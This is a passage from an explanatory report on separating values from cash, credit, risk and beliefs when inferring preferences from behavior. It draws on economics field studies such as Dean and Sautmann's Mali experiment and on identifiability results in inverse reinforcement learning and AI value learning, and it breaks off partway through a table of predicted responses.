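# Separating values from constraints and beliefs when inferring preferences from behavior

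## How one choice can fit several explanations

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to put a value on things like clean water and insurance. Designers of AI systems use it to build software for users who have never written down, and perhaps could not write down, everything they want. Both groups face the same difficulty, because what people want is only one of several causes of what they do. What people buy also depends on their cash and credit, the savings or relatives they can fall back on, what they have noticed and what they believe. Two people who want the same things may act differently if any of these differ, and anyone who infers their preferences from their actions alone will wrongly conclude that they want different things. Research on separating values from constraints and beliefs tries to identify which parts of behavior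 come from each cause. Much of the evidence comes from field experiments in poor countries, where a few dollars can decide what a household buys.

### Revealed preference

Inferring what people want directly from what they choose is called revealed preference, and the method dates from the economist Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that if a consumer chose a bundle of goods x when another bundle y was also available, for instance because y cost less, the consumer prefers x to y. At prices p, choosing x reveals a preference for x over every y for which p·x ≥ p·y. The method needs no access to the consumer's mind, and it can be tested, because a consumer who picked x when y was available should not pick y on another day when x is available. Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite list of purchases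 that passes a version of this test fits some utility function, meaning a way of assigning numbers to bundles such that each purchase had the highest number of any bundle the consumer could afford.

The principle treats the available options more carefully than it treats the chooser. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the traditional practice as observing choices "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". They think that inferring well-being from choice, with sensible supporting assumptions, is the best scientific approach yet formulated. But they object that the supporting assumptions drive the conclusions and cannot be observed in the choices.

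AI research adopted the idea along with the assumptions. A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their behavior or feedback and acts on the result. The argument for building one is that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective will sooner or later pursue the wrong one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, therefore proposes machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them. Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods for doing this. It infers a reward function (the machine-learning name for a utility function) from observed actions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find much the same assumption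 in the training of chatbots on people's comparisons between answers, and in recommender systems, whose designers often presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% did not define values. The 82% figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because they collected papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles.

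Learning from behavior also has a practical advantage, because people are poor at describing what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. An agent given a person's 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's decisions on new pairs, while an agent given the instructions predicted 71%. As few as two past choices did as well as the instructions. The gap is modest, and the setting suits revealed preference unusually well, since participants could take either lottery for free and saw both options and their true odds on the screen. A poor household deciding whether to buy something may have none of these advantages. The score also measures only how well an agent predicts choices, which is different from knowing what the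 chooser wants.

### Five households and a water filter

Telling the causes apart requires precise terms. A person's *values* are what they care about for its own sake, such as a child's health. A *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes, which a utility function represents. A *constraint* is a limit on which options a person can take, whatever they want. A *liquidity constraint* is too little cash or affordable credit to buy something now that will later be worth more than it costs. *Risk exposure* is how far a bad outcome would cut a person's consumption, given their savings, insurance and help from others. A *belief* is the probability a person gives to an outcome, which may differ from the true probability. *Attention* is which options and features a person notices and weighs when choosing. *Willingness to pay* is the highest price at which a person would buy something now. Any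 of the other factors defined here can change it, so it does not measure values alone.

In an invented example, a seller offers a household a water filter for 10 dollars, and the household does not buy it. At least five different households would behave this way. Each has money to spare, knows about the filter and trusts it to work, unless its description below says otherwise.

- The *low-value* household puts the health gain at 8 dollars.
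- The *cash-short* household puts it at 50 dollars, but has 6 dollars and no credit.
- The *doubting* household puts it at 50 dollars if the filter works, and believes that it works with probability 0.1.
- The *exposed* household puts it at 50 dollars and has 12 dollars, its only reserve against a bad month.
- The *unaware* household would put it at 50 dollars, but has never considered the filter.

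A refusal shows that at least one of the conditions for buying the filter failed, but not which one. Let v be what a working filter is worth to the household, p the probability it assigns to the filter working, m the money it can get, and r the harm it expects from running down its reserve. The household buys only if it has noticed the filter, m is at least 10, and pv − r is more than 10. For the low-value household, pv is 8. For the doubting household, it is 0.1 × 50, or 5. For the exposed household, suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a bad month, and that facing one with 2 dollars instead of 12 would do what the household considers 200 dollars' worth of harm. Then r is 50, which leaves nothing of the filter's value.

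Strictly applied, Samuelson's principle goes wrong less often here than one might expect. The filter was never within the cash-short household's means, so its refusal reveals nothing about the filter. The exposed household really does prefer 12 dollars in hand to a filter and 2 dollars. The doubting household really does prefer 10 dollars to what it takes for a one-in-ten chance of clean water. These are true statements about packages, and the error lies in the next step, from "declined this package" to "does not much want clean water". (The unaware household is the awkward one. It compared nothing with anything, so treating its inaction as a choice is already a mistake.)

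A change in their circumstances would distinguish the households. Suppose each receives a general-purpose loan of 10 dollars, a demonstration that the filter works, insurance that pays out in a bad month and collects its premium later, or a reminder that the filter exists.

| Household | Loan | Demonstration | Insurance | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | declines | declines | declines | declines |
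| Cash-short | buys | declines | declines | declines |
| Doubting | declines | buys | declines | declines |
| Exposed | buys, if repayment can wait out a bad month | declines | buys | declines |
| Unaware | does not buy | buys | does not buy | buys |

The table does not separate the households cleanly. A loan can lead the exposed household to buy as well as the cash-short one, because borrowing leaves its reserve intact. A demonstration leads the unaware household to buy simply by showing it a filter, and a loan would do the same if the lender mentioned what it was for. Still, the households respond differently to these interventions, even though they all refused the filter at first. Many field experiments rely on such differences, including one in Nairobi that offered credit for efficient stoves.

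Real households can also have two of these problems at once. A household with 6 dollars, no credit and a belief of 0.1 will buy the filter only if it gets both a loan and a demonstration. An experimenter who offered only the loan might conclude that cash did not matter.

Prices also sort the households badly. If the price falls to 7 dollars, the low-value household buys, but the cash-short household still refuses because it has only 6 dollars, and the doubting household still refuses because it expects only 5 dollars of benefit. A subsidy program that used willingness to pay to measure need would rank the low-value household above the other two, even though they each value the same health gain more than six times as much.

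### Why repeated refusals do not settle it

Observing more choices can make this problem worse, even when the learner allows for human error, as value learners usually do. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably people take the better option. In the filter example, if utility is measured in dollars, β is 0.1, which allows for a good deal of error, and the learner considers only the price and the household's value, then a household with a value of 8 dollars refuses about 55% of the time and one with a value of 50 dollars about 2% of the time. A single refusal therefore favors the low value by about thirty to one, and three refusals favor it by more than 28,000 to one. But the cash-short household refuses all three times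 because it has only 6 dollars each time. The model treats mistakes as random and independent, while these refusals all result from the same lack of cash, so extra data make the learner more certain, wrongly, that the household places a low value on the filter.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that inferring a mental state from behavior requires a psychological model, just as interpreting sonar requires a physical one. A submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. More data improve predictions of behavior, but inferring the mental state still requires the model. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), algorithms that learn preferences by observing users fail to reflect those preferences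 when psychological biases affect what the users do. Both works are mainly about biases such as weak self-control, but the argument also applies to poverty, because being 4 dollars short can keep people from acting on what they want just as a lack of willpower can.

### Acting on the wrong reading

A system that misreads a refusal can act on the mistake, whereas an economist would publish a wrong number. For example, a shopping assistant, or a program that allocates subsidized goods, might record the refusal as "value below 10 dollars" and stop offering filters. This spares the low-value household offers it doesn't want. The other four households do want a filter, but they lose the chance to get one on terms they could have accepted, such as with a loan or after a demonstration. The error also persists, because a household that gets no more offers can't make the purchase that would correct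 the record.

The chapter *Whose Preferences?* in the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences gives an example in which an AI assistant learns to help scientists write peer reviews. One reviewer, a senior professor with a light teaching load, writes 800 words per paper. Another, a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks, writes 400 around midnight. A designer who takes length for thoroughness collects more data from the professor. The assistant then helps the professor well and the postdoc badly, so the postdoc uses it less and the professor's share of the data grows. In the course's model, a 10% initial advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. That figure comes from an assumed link between data and quality, not from measurements of a real system, but the loop favors the professor whatever the exact number.

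A system that misreads behavior can also supply too much. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. As the owner eats them, the pantry orders larger bags and then more of them, which undoes the owner's effort to limit the supply.

It would also be a mistake to explain away every refusal. If a designer is always free to assume a hidden obstacle, the low-value household can never successfully refuse a loan, and a system that presses one on it leaves it owing at least 10 dollars for a benefit worth 8. Taking people's choices at face value at least protects them from this. A designer who departs from face value needs evidence about the particular obstacle.

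Such evidence can come from a related choice, as an example from Kőszegi and Rabin shows. After a coin lands heads three times, a woman chooses a bet paying 85 dollars on heads and 120 on tails over one paying 120 on heads and 90 on tails. Since she presumably likes money equally well either way, the choice shows that she thinks tails is due. After three heads, she also prefers a bet paying 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one paying 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. If an observer assumes that she knows the coin is fair, she appears to be turning down more of both fruits. But an observer who has learned her belief from the money bets can infer that she likes oranges better, because she expects tails and is therefore choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples. Some recent AI designs attempt this kind of joint inference. *MindZero* (2026), for example, treats assistance as a problem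 of inferring a user's beliefs and goals together from their sequence of actions.

### The order of work

The filter case suggests an order for considering the causes. The first question, before any correction, is identification, which means whether the data, however plentiful, allow only one value of the quantity being estimated. Behavior alone usually does not identify preferences, so every later step needs some outside information or assumption. Cash and credit come next, because a household that cannot pay reveals little about anything else. Exposure to risk is third, since a household may have the money but be unable to spare it, and attention is last.

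Researchers need to measure beliefs separately. Many studies instead assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs equal the true probabilities. If the filter works nine times in ten, that assumption would lead researchers to estimate the doubting household's value at about 11 dollars or less, when the actual value is 50 dollars.

Because these problems occur together, the separate corrections eventually have to be combined in one model. Structural estimation does this by fitting an explicit account of preferences, beliefs and constraints to data on choices. With such estimates, it is reasonable to compare rich and poor, and to ask whether hardship has changed what people value as well as what they can do. This report covers AI systems after economics because they face the same problems, often with less information. A log of clicks, for example, seldom includes the user's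 bank balance. Their characteristic failure is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of how people choose and how they actually choose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system can itself form the preferences the system is meant to learn, a complication the filter seller hardly faces.

The last step is to check the explanation. Even a model with the wrong explanation can easily predict more refusals from the cash-short household. A harder test is a counterfactual, which is a prediction of behavior or welfare under conditions not present in the data, such as what that household will do if somebody lends it 10 dollars.

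## Working out what behavior alone can reveal

Many different preferences fit a person's behavior equally well, even if the observer can watch for as long as necessary and the person makes no systematic mistakes. Outside information can narrow the preferences down to one. If the observer does not know how well the person chooses, any preference fits the behavior, including the exact opposite of the true one.

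### Nine unknowns and two observations

Many choices matter mainly because of their consequences, so the usual model in this work, the Markov decision process, follows a person over time. In each period the person is in some state s and takes an action a. The action brings an immediate reward r(s,a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Since the aim is to explain behavior, these are the probabilities the person believes, whether or not they are right. A reward t periods away counts for γ^t of its full amount, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the person tries to maximize the expected total of these discounted rewards. Economists call fitting this model to data dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the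 two fields began independently and converged on similar mathematics.

With two states and two actions, the model has nine unknowns. There are four rewards, one for each combination of state and action. Each combination also needs one number to describe beliefs, because the probability of moving to one state fixes the probability of moving to the other, and that makes four more. The discount factor is the ninth. Against these, an observer who watches forever learns two numbers, namely how often the person takes the first action in each state. In general there are 1 + |S|²|A| unknowns and |S|(|A| − 1) observable choice probabilities, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Ten states and three actions give 301 unknowns and 20 observations. (The count leaves out β, the reliability of choice in the Boltzmann model, because doubling β and halving every reward changes nothing.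 The examples below set it to 1.)

Even if the observer knows the beliefs and the discount factor, the small case has four unknown rewards and only two observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observations always leave one number per state undetermined.

### A household that seems to enjoy buying cartridges

Suppose a household owns a water filter that needs a new 4-dollar cartridge every month. If the household pays this month, its water is clean next month, and if it skips, its water is dirty. A month of clean water is worth 6 dollars to the household, and γ is 0.9. Paying costs 4 dollars now for a benefit worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 dollars, so it beats skipping by 1.4 dollars. Under the Boltzmann model, the household pays in about 80% of months. An observer can infer the 1.4-dollar difference from the 80%, but very different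 rewards could produce the same difference.

One way to construct them is reward shaping. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Behavior stays the same because the added terms cancel over time. This month's bonus of γh(s′) is followed next month by a deduction of h(s′), which is worth exactly γh(s′) today. Over the whole future, all that is left is −h for the current state, and no action can change that.

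For the household, let h be 6 when the water is clean and 0 when it is dirty. Paying in a clean month then has a shaped reward of 2 + 5.4 − 6 = 1.4.

| Water this month | Action | Water next month | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Pay | Clean | −4 | 1.4 |
| Dirty | Skip | Dirty | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Pay | Clean | 2 | 1.4 |
| Clean | Skip | Dirty | 6 | 0 |

The shaped reward describes a household that doesn't care about clean water and gets $1.40 worth of pleasure from buying a cartridge. That household also pays in 80% of months, and no amount of payment data would distinguish it from the real one.

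The difference appears when the transitions change. Suppose the town installs free piped water, so that the water is clean whatever the household does. Under the true reward, a cartridge is now a waste of 4 dollars, and the household buys one in about 2% of months. Under the shaped reward, it still buys one in 80% of months. An official who used the shaped reward to decide whether to lay the pipe would also get the benefit wrong, because clean water is worth 6 dollars a month under the true reward and nothing under the shaped one.

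Some predictions are the same under both rewards, though. If the town instead subsidizes cartridges by 1 dollar, the advantage of paying is 2.4 dollars under both rewards, and both predict purchases in about 92% of months. A known change in payoffs that leaves the transitions unchanged has the same effect on behavior under every shaped version of the reward. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some counterfactuals are identified even when the reward is not, so a researcher who only needs to predict the response to a subsidy may not have to identify the reward.

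Shaping is also the only ambiguity of this kind. If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in this model, with the same beliefs and discount factor, they differ only by shaping with some function h. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out this result, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. An observer can therefore assign any total value to each state and still find a reward that fits. Assigning zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability, which fits perfectly but amounts to assuming that people like doing whatever they usually do.

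### Information that narrows the answer

Assuming rational expectations removes four of the nine unknowns, because it replaces the person's beliefs with the true probabilities, which an observer can estimate from data. Researchers usually assume a value for the discount factor as well, which removes one more. That leaves four unknown rewards and only two observations, so these assumptions are not enough to determine the rewards. The assumption of rational expectations can also be wrong, as it would be for the doubting household in the filter example.

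The missing two numbers can come from an *anchor action*, an action whose reward the observer already knows in every state. In Kang's derivation, the choice probabilities first give the difference in total value between each action and the anchor. The anchor's known reward then links each state's total value to the values of the states that may follow it. This gives one equation per state, enough to solve for all the state values. Finally, subtracting the discounted future value from each action's total value leaves its immediate reward.

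Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences and fit any behavior. Rawat and Rust think the assumption is "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can give wrong counterfactuals even when the fit is perfect. Both are right, but the warning matters more for anyone who wants to know what people value. In the cartridge example, a household that skips in a clean month still drinks clean water, which is worth 6 dollars. An observer might naturally set the reward for skipping to zero, because the household spends nothing and seems to get nothing, but this leaves out the 6 dollars and produces exactly the shaped reward in the table. To set the anchor correctly, the observer would need to know the value of clean water, which the exercise was supposed to find out.

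Anchors are more believable when an action has a price or ends the person's involvement. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the researcher could specify its cost. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of people reading serialized fiction, in which the anchor was to stop reading. A reader who drops a story plausibly gets nothing more from it. That assumption is harder to make about someone who stops buying clean water, because they still have to drink something.

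### Watching the same person in different circumstances

The observer can also change the person's circumstances. Once the piped water arrives, paying for a cartridge no longer affects the future, so the household's choices reveal only the immediate cost, which is 4 dollars. Before the pipe, paying had a net advantage of 1.4 dollars, so the expected benefit next month must have been worth 5.4 dollars. Dividing by 0.9 gives 6 dollars for a month of clean water. The observer needs the choices from both before and after the pipe to find this correct value.

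Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can identify a reward, up to an added constant, by seeing optimal behavior under it in two environments that differ enough. The environments differ enough when no reshaping of the reward, except by a constant, leaves behavior unchanged in both. Observing two people with different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for identifying the reward from two people who differ in their transitions, discount factors or both.

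In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first set aside differences that never affect behavior, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents, which they call representational. They then consider experimental unidentifiability, which a new environment can remove. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to square x. It might also like square y a little, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can reveal this, and making x farther away shows how much the agent likes y compared with x.

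If the experimenter can set every transition freely, Amin and Singh's method needs few experiments. The experimenter first offers the agent a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so finding it among 1,024 states takes about ten rounds. Finding the worst state takes about as many. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the error allowed.

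Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to suppose that a learner can arbitrarily change someone's environment, so they also study a 10-by-10 grid in which the experimenter can only build walls. The true rewards were 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. With a single maze, even the best of 1,300 set-ups gave reward estimates that were off by more than 5, half the range of the true rewards, on at least one square.

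With people, the change has to be large enough to distinguish from sampling error. Suppose that instead of installing a pipe, the town supplies clean water in only 5% of the months when the household would otherwise have had dirty water. In theory this also identifies the value of clean water, but an error of 0.1 in the measured change in the advantage of paying would shift the estimate by about 2.2 dollars, compared with about 0.11 dollars for the pipe. A large change, however, can make purchases rare. A household that buys a cartridge in 2% of months does so about once in four and a half years, so a researcher would have to pool many households to measure that rate.

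Pooling relies on a strong assumption, because the theorems require the reward to be the same in both environments or for both people. That may be reasonable for one household before and after it gets piped water, if it understands that the new water is clean. It is much less reasonable when comparing rich and poor households, since researchers are often trying to find out whether the two groups want the same things. Randomly assigning a change, like the loans and demonstrations in the filter example, makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so researchers do not have to assume that people living in different circumstances share the same values.

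### Discounting that changes with time

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which each period of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Much evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later, so people can change their minds merely because time has passed.

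Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one period later, and 30 for the benefit one period after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

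The person's behavior depends on how they handle the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naive* person buys it and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and never buys it. All three have the same rewards and discount function, but an observer who did not know how each handled the conflict could easily conclude that only the resolute one cared about fitness.

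Knowing the kind of person does not remove the ambiguity either. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated people, behavior identifies the reward only up to a modified form of shaping, whatever the discount function. This matters for a system meant to help people follow through on their plans, which would have to use a reward learned from impatient behavior to work out what a more consistent person would do. The reward is too ambiguous for that in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. For any true reward, another fits the behavior equally well but makes different behavior optimal under exponential discounting, unless exponential discounting and the person's own discounting give the next period the same weight relative to the present.

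In the cartridge example, shaping left the household's behavior unchanged because the added terms canceled at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5 they no longer cancel. Under the true reward, the household then does better to skip the cartridge, which costs 4 dollars and brings a benefit worth 3, but under the shaped reward it still does better to pay. An observer with the wrong reward can therefore rely on it only while using the discount factor that produced the behavior.

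### If the person may not be choosing well

Boltzmann rationality allows for random errors, but it still assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what is left without this assumption. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result. At least four pairs would explain the household's purchases:

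- It wants clean water, dislikes spending money and tends to choose the better action.
- It wants dirty water, likes spending money and tends to choose the worse action.
- It wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- It wants only to do whatever it is doing at the moment.

An anti-rational planner with a negated reward produces the same behavior as a rational planner with the original reward, because the two reversals cancel. More generally, any reward function fits any behavior, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behavior anyway. Whatever a system does based on its guess about the reward, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is therefore at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out.

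Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one remains when the observer changes the environment. A planner accounts for behavior in every situation, so each of the four households could stop buying cartridges when the piped water arrives. The observer could predict everything the household will ever do and still not know whether clean water is good for it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not help a learner rule out the anti-rational household, absurd as it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. Their argument has three parts.

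1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can run the planner on the reward and produce the behavior. So the behavior itself is hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Given the behavior, another short program can construct the habit pair, or the pair that wants only to do what it does. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Given the true pair, adding two minus signs produces the anti-rational one, which is about equally complex.

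Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the habit pair, because it contains information that the behavior does not. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of the planner would have to state the size of every such bias. What counts as a bias also varies between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim about complexity a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

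The result has a loophole, since "about equally complex" allows a gap of some fixed size. Under the usual formula, a program only ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the prior probability, which would normally settle the choice. But the true pair isn't necessarily the shorter one. Reversing the signs of the anti-rational pair gives back the true pair, so which is shorter depends on details of the programming language. Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the habit pair, and limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner rules out none of the bad pairs that it needs to. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the habit pair, but mixtures of the bad pairs could still pass.

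### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonably rational behavior, and that it cannot get these assumptions from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions of this kind.

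One such assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute, is enough to rule out the anti-rational household. Cases where both explanations are sensible are harder. In one example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably does not have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. The two motives are opposites in this hand, yet both fit her call. An observer could distinguish them by looking at how Alice reached her decision, but only if the observer knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

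*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives examples of what the assumptions might be. Some are so obvious that people rarely state them, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others cover how to settle conflicts within a person, for instance that moral values matter more than tastes, or that the person would want to be rid of unconscious prejudices. Still others cover how to extend preferences to new situations. According to the paper, the full list would be too complex to write out by hand. It compares the assumptions to the labeled examples in semi-supervised learning, where an algorithm learns from a few labeled cases and many unlabeled ones.

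*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) restricts the planner to a family of plausible biases and infers the bias and the preferences together. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) supplements people's choices with their written reasons for them, and uses language-processing software to classify the values behind those reasons. This adds evidence but assumes that people know their reasons and report them honestly, and Alice might do neither.

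*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind a choice "from the choice itself", at fine resolution and with calibrated uncertainty. It studies social preferences, such as how much people care about what others receive, using a richer utility model than earlier work did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method assumes a planner, which is a model of how people turn values into choices. Choices can reveal a great deal once the planner is fixed, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed model.

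Even a correct model of the planner may not be enough to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) tested this with simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The observer knew how the players made decisions, and the players had only two values, wealth and fairness, but different preferences could still lead to the same play.

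The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to preference inference than it first appears, but it does show that some of the information has to come from outside the behavior. We can dismiss the interpretation that a household wants dirty water. But when someone pays for a gym membership and doesn't exercise, an observer has to decide whether the mistake was buying the membership or skipping the exercise, and watching the person for longer will not settle it.

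Much of the difference between rich and poor households is easier to deal with. An observer who sees only purchases has to treat a lack of cash as part of the planner, along with the other unexplained reasons why a household does not buy what it wants. An observer who also knows that the household has only 6 dollars can treat the shortage as part of its circumstances, and needs no theory of rationality to see that it cannot buy something that costs 10 dollars.

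## Allowing for shortage of cash and credit

Most shortages of cash are less clear-cut than having only 6 dollars for a 10-dollar filter. A household with 12 dollars can pay for the filter, but it may have to borrow for next week's food from a lender who charges a lot. If it doesn't buy the filter, it gives up months of clean water to keep 10 dollars today. To an observer who doesn't know about the lender, the household seems either indifferent to clean water or so impatient that it hardly values later benefits. Droughts create the same confusion. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* points out that people who need money for food today may look impatient even though their preferences haven't changed.

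A shortage of cash also distorts the usual way of measuring impatience, so measuring it separately may not show whether a person is impatient or just short of cash.

### What choices between money now and money later measure

In a money-now-or-later task, a researcher offers someone a series of choices, such as 100 francs today or 300 next week, then 150 today or 300 next week. Most people switch to the earlier payment once it is large enough. A person who switches at 150 francs wants about 2 francs next week for each franc given up today. This ratio is the person's *required return*, and a required return of 2 is commonly read as a discount factor of 1/2.

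In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) found 222 studies that measured time preferences, more than 60% of which used choices between sums of money paid on different dates. They warn that the usual interpretation of these choices assumes people consume each payment as soon as it arrives. Only people who cannot move money between dates at all, or who never look ahead, would do that.

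*Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) illustrates the problem with a two-period example. Two people each earn 3 dollars now and 3 dollars later, and can borrow or save at zero interest. Utility in each period is the logarithm of consumption, so an extra dollar adds about 1/c to utility when consumption is c. The patient person has a discount factor of 1 and consumes 3 dollars in each period. The impatient person has a discount factor of 1/2, borrows a dollar, and consumes 4 dollars now and 2 later. An extra dollar is worth 1/3 to the patient person in either period. It is worth 1/4 to the impatient person now, and also 1/4 later (1/2 × 1/2). Both therefore have a required return of 1 and make the same choices in the task, although the impatient person gives later utility half as much weight.

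A small change to the example makes the task rank people in the wrong order. Suppose that free credit stops at 1 dollar, and that a moneylender lends more but requires 2 dollars back for each dollar. This doesn't affect the first two people, since the impatient one borrows exactly 1 dollar. But a third person, who is patient and earns 1 dollar now and 7 later, borrows the free dollar and another 50 cents from the moneylender.

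| Person | Discount factor | Income now and later | Consumption now and later | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 |
| Impatient | 1/2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| Patient but short of cash | 1 | 1 and 7 | 2.5 and 5 | 2 |

An observer who measured impatience by the required return would infer a discount factor of 1/2 for the third person and 1 for the impatient person.

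The general rule takes only a few steps to derive. A person with incomes y₀ and y₁ chooses savings s to maximize u(y₀ − s) + γu(y₁ + R(s)), where γ is the discount factor and R(s) is what savings of s turn into by the next period. For a borrower, s is negative and R(s) is minus the debt to repay. At the best choice of s, moving one more dollar between the periods brings no gain, so

u′(c₀) = γR′(s)u′(c₁),

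where u′(c) is the utility of an extra dollar at consumption c. In the task, a small payment a₀ today adds a₀u′(c₀), and a payment a₁ next period adds γa₁u′(c₁). The person therefore waits only if a₁/a₀ is greater than u′(c₀)/(γu′(c₁)), and by the equation above this is simply R′(s). The required return is the cost of the last dollar borrowed or, for a saver, the return on the last dollar saved.

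Patience still matters indirectly, because impatient people tend to borrow more, and the interest rate people face usually rises with their debt. Dean and Sautmann explain that it rises because people use their cheapest sources of credit first, and each source has a limit. A household short of money exhausts its credit at the local store before it takes a loan with interest. But a bad harvest could also lead a household to borrow more and face the same high rate.

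The result only requires people to notice that a dollar is worth more to them in a week when they are short of money. They do not have to use the experimental money strategically, such as by paying off a loan. Some people may judge each offer without considering the rest of their finances, a habit called *narrow bracketing*. The task would then measure discounting, so it matters whether people's answers change with their finances.

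### Three weeks of choices in Mali

Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 households in Bamako, the capital of Mali, in the fall of 2012. All had young children and had passed a health program's means test, which excluded anyone with a savings account or a salaried job. In each of three consecutive weeks, the head of the household chose between 300 francs (about 60 cents) a week later and amounts from 50 to 400 francs that day. Surveyors also recorded the week's income and spending, including unexpected costs from illness, theft or damage. They visited every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. A first round, with only future payments, showed participants that the surveyors would come back and pay.

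The possible explanations predict different patterns in the required return.

| If households... | After extra income | After an emergency | With higher savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore their finances in the task | no change | no change | no change |
| can borrow and save freely at one rate | no change | no change | no change |
| cannot borrow or save at all | falls | rises | no change |
| pay more for credit as they borrow more | falls | rises | falls |

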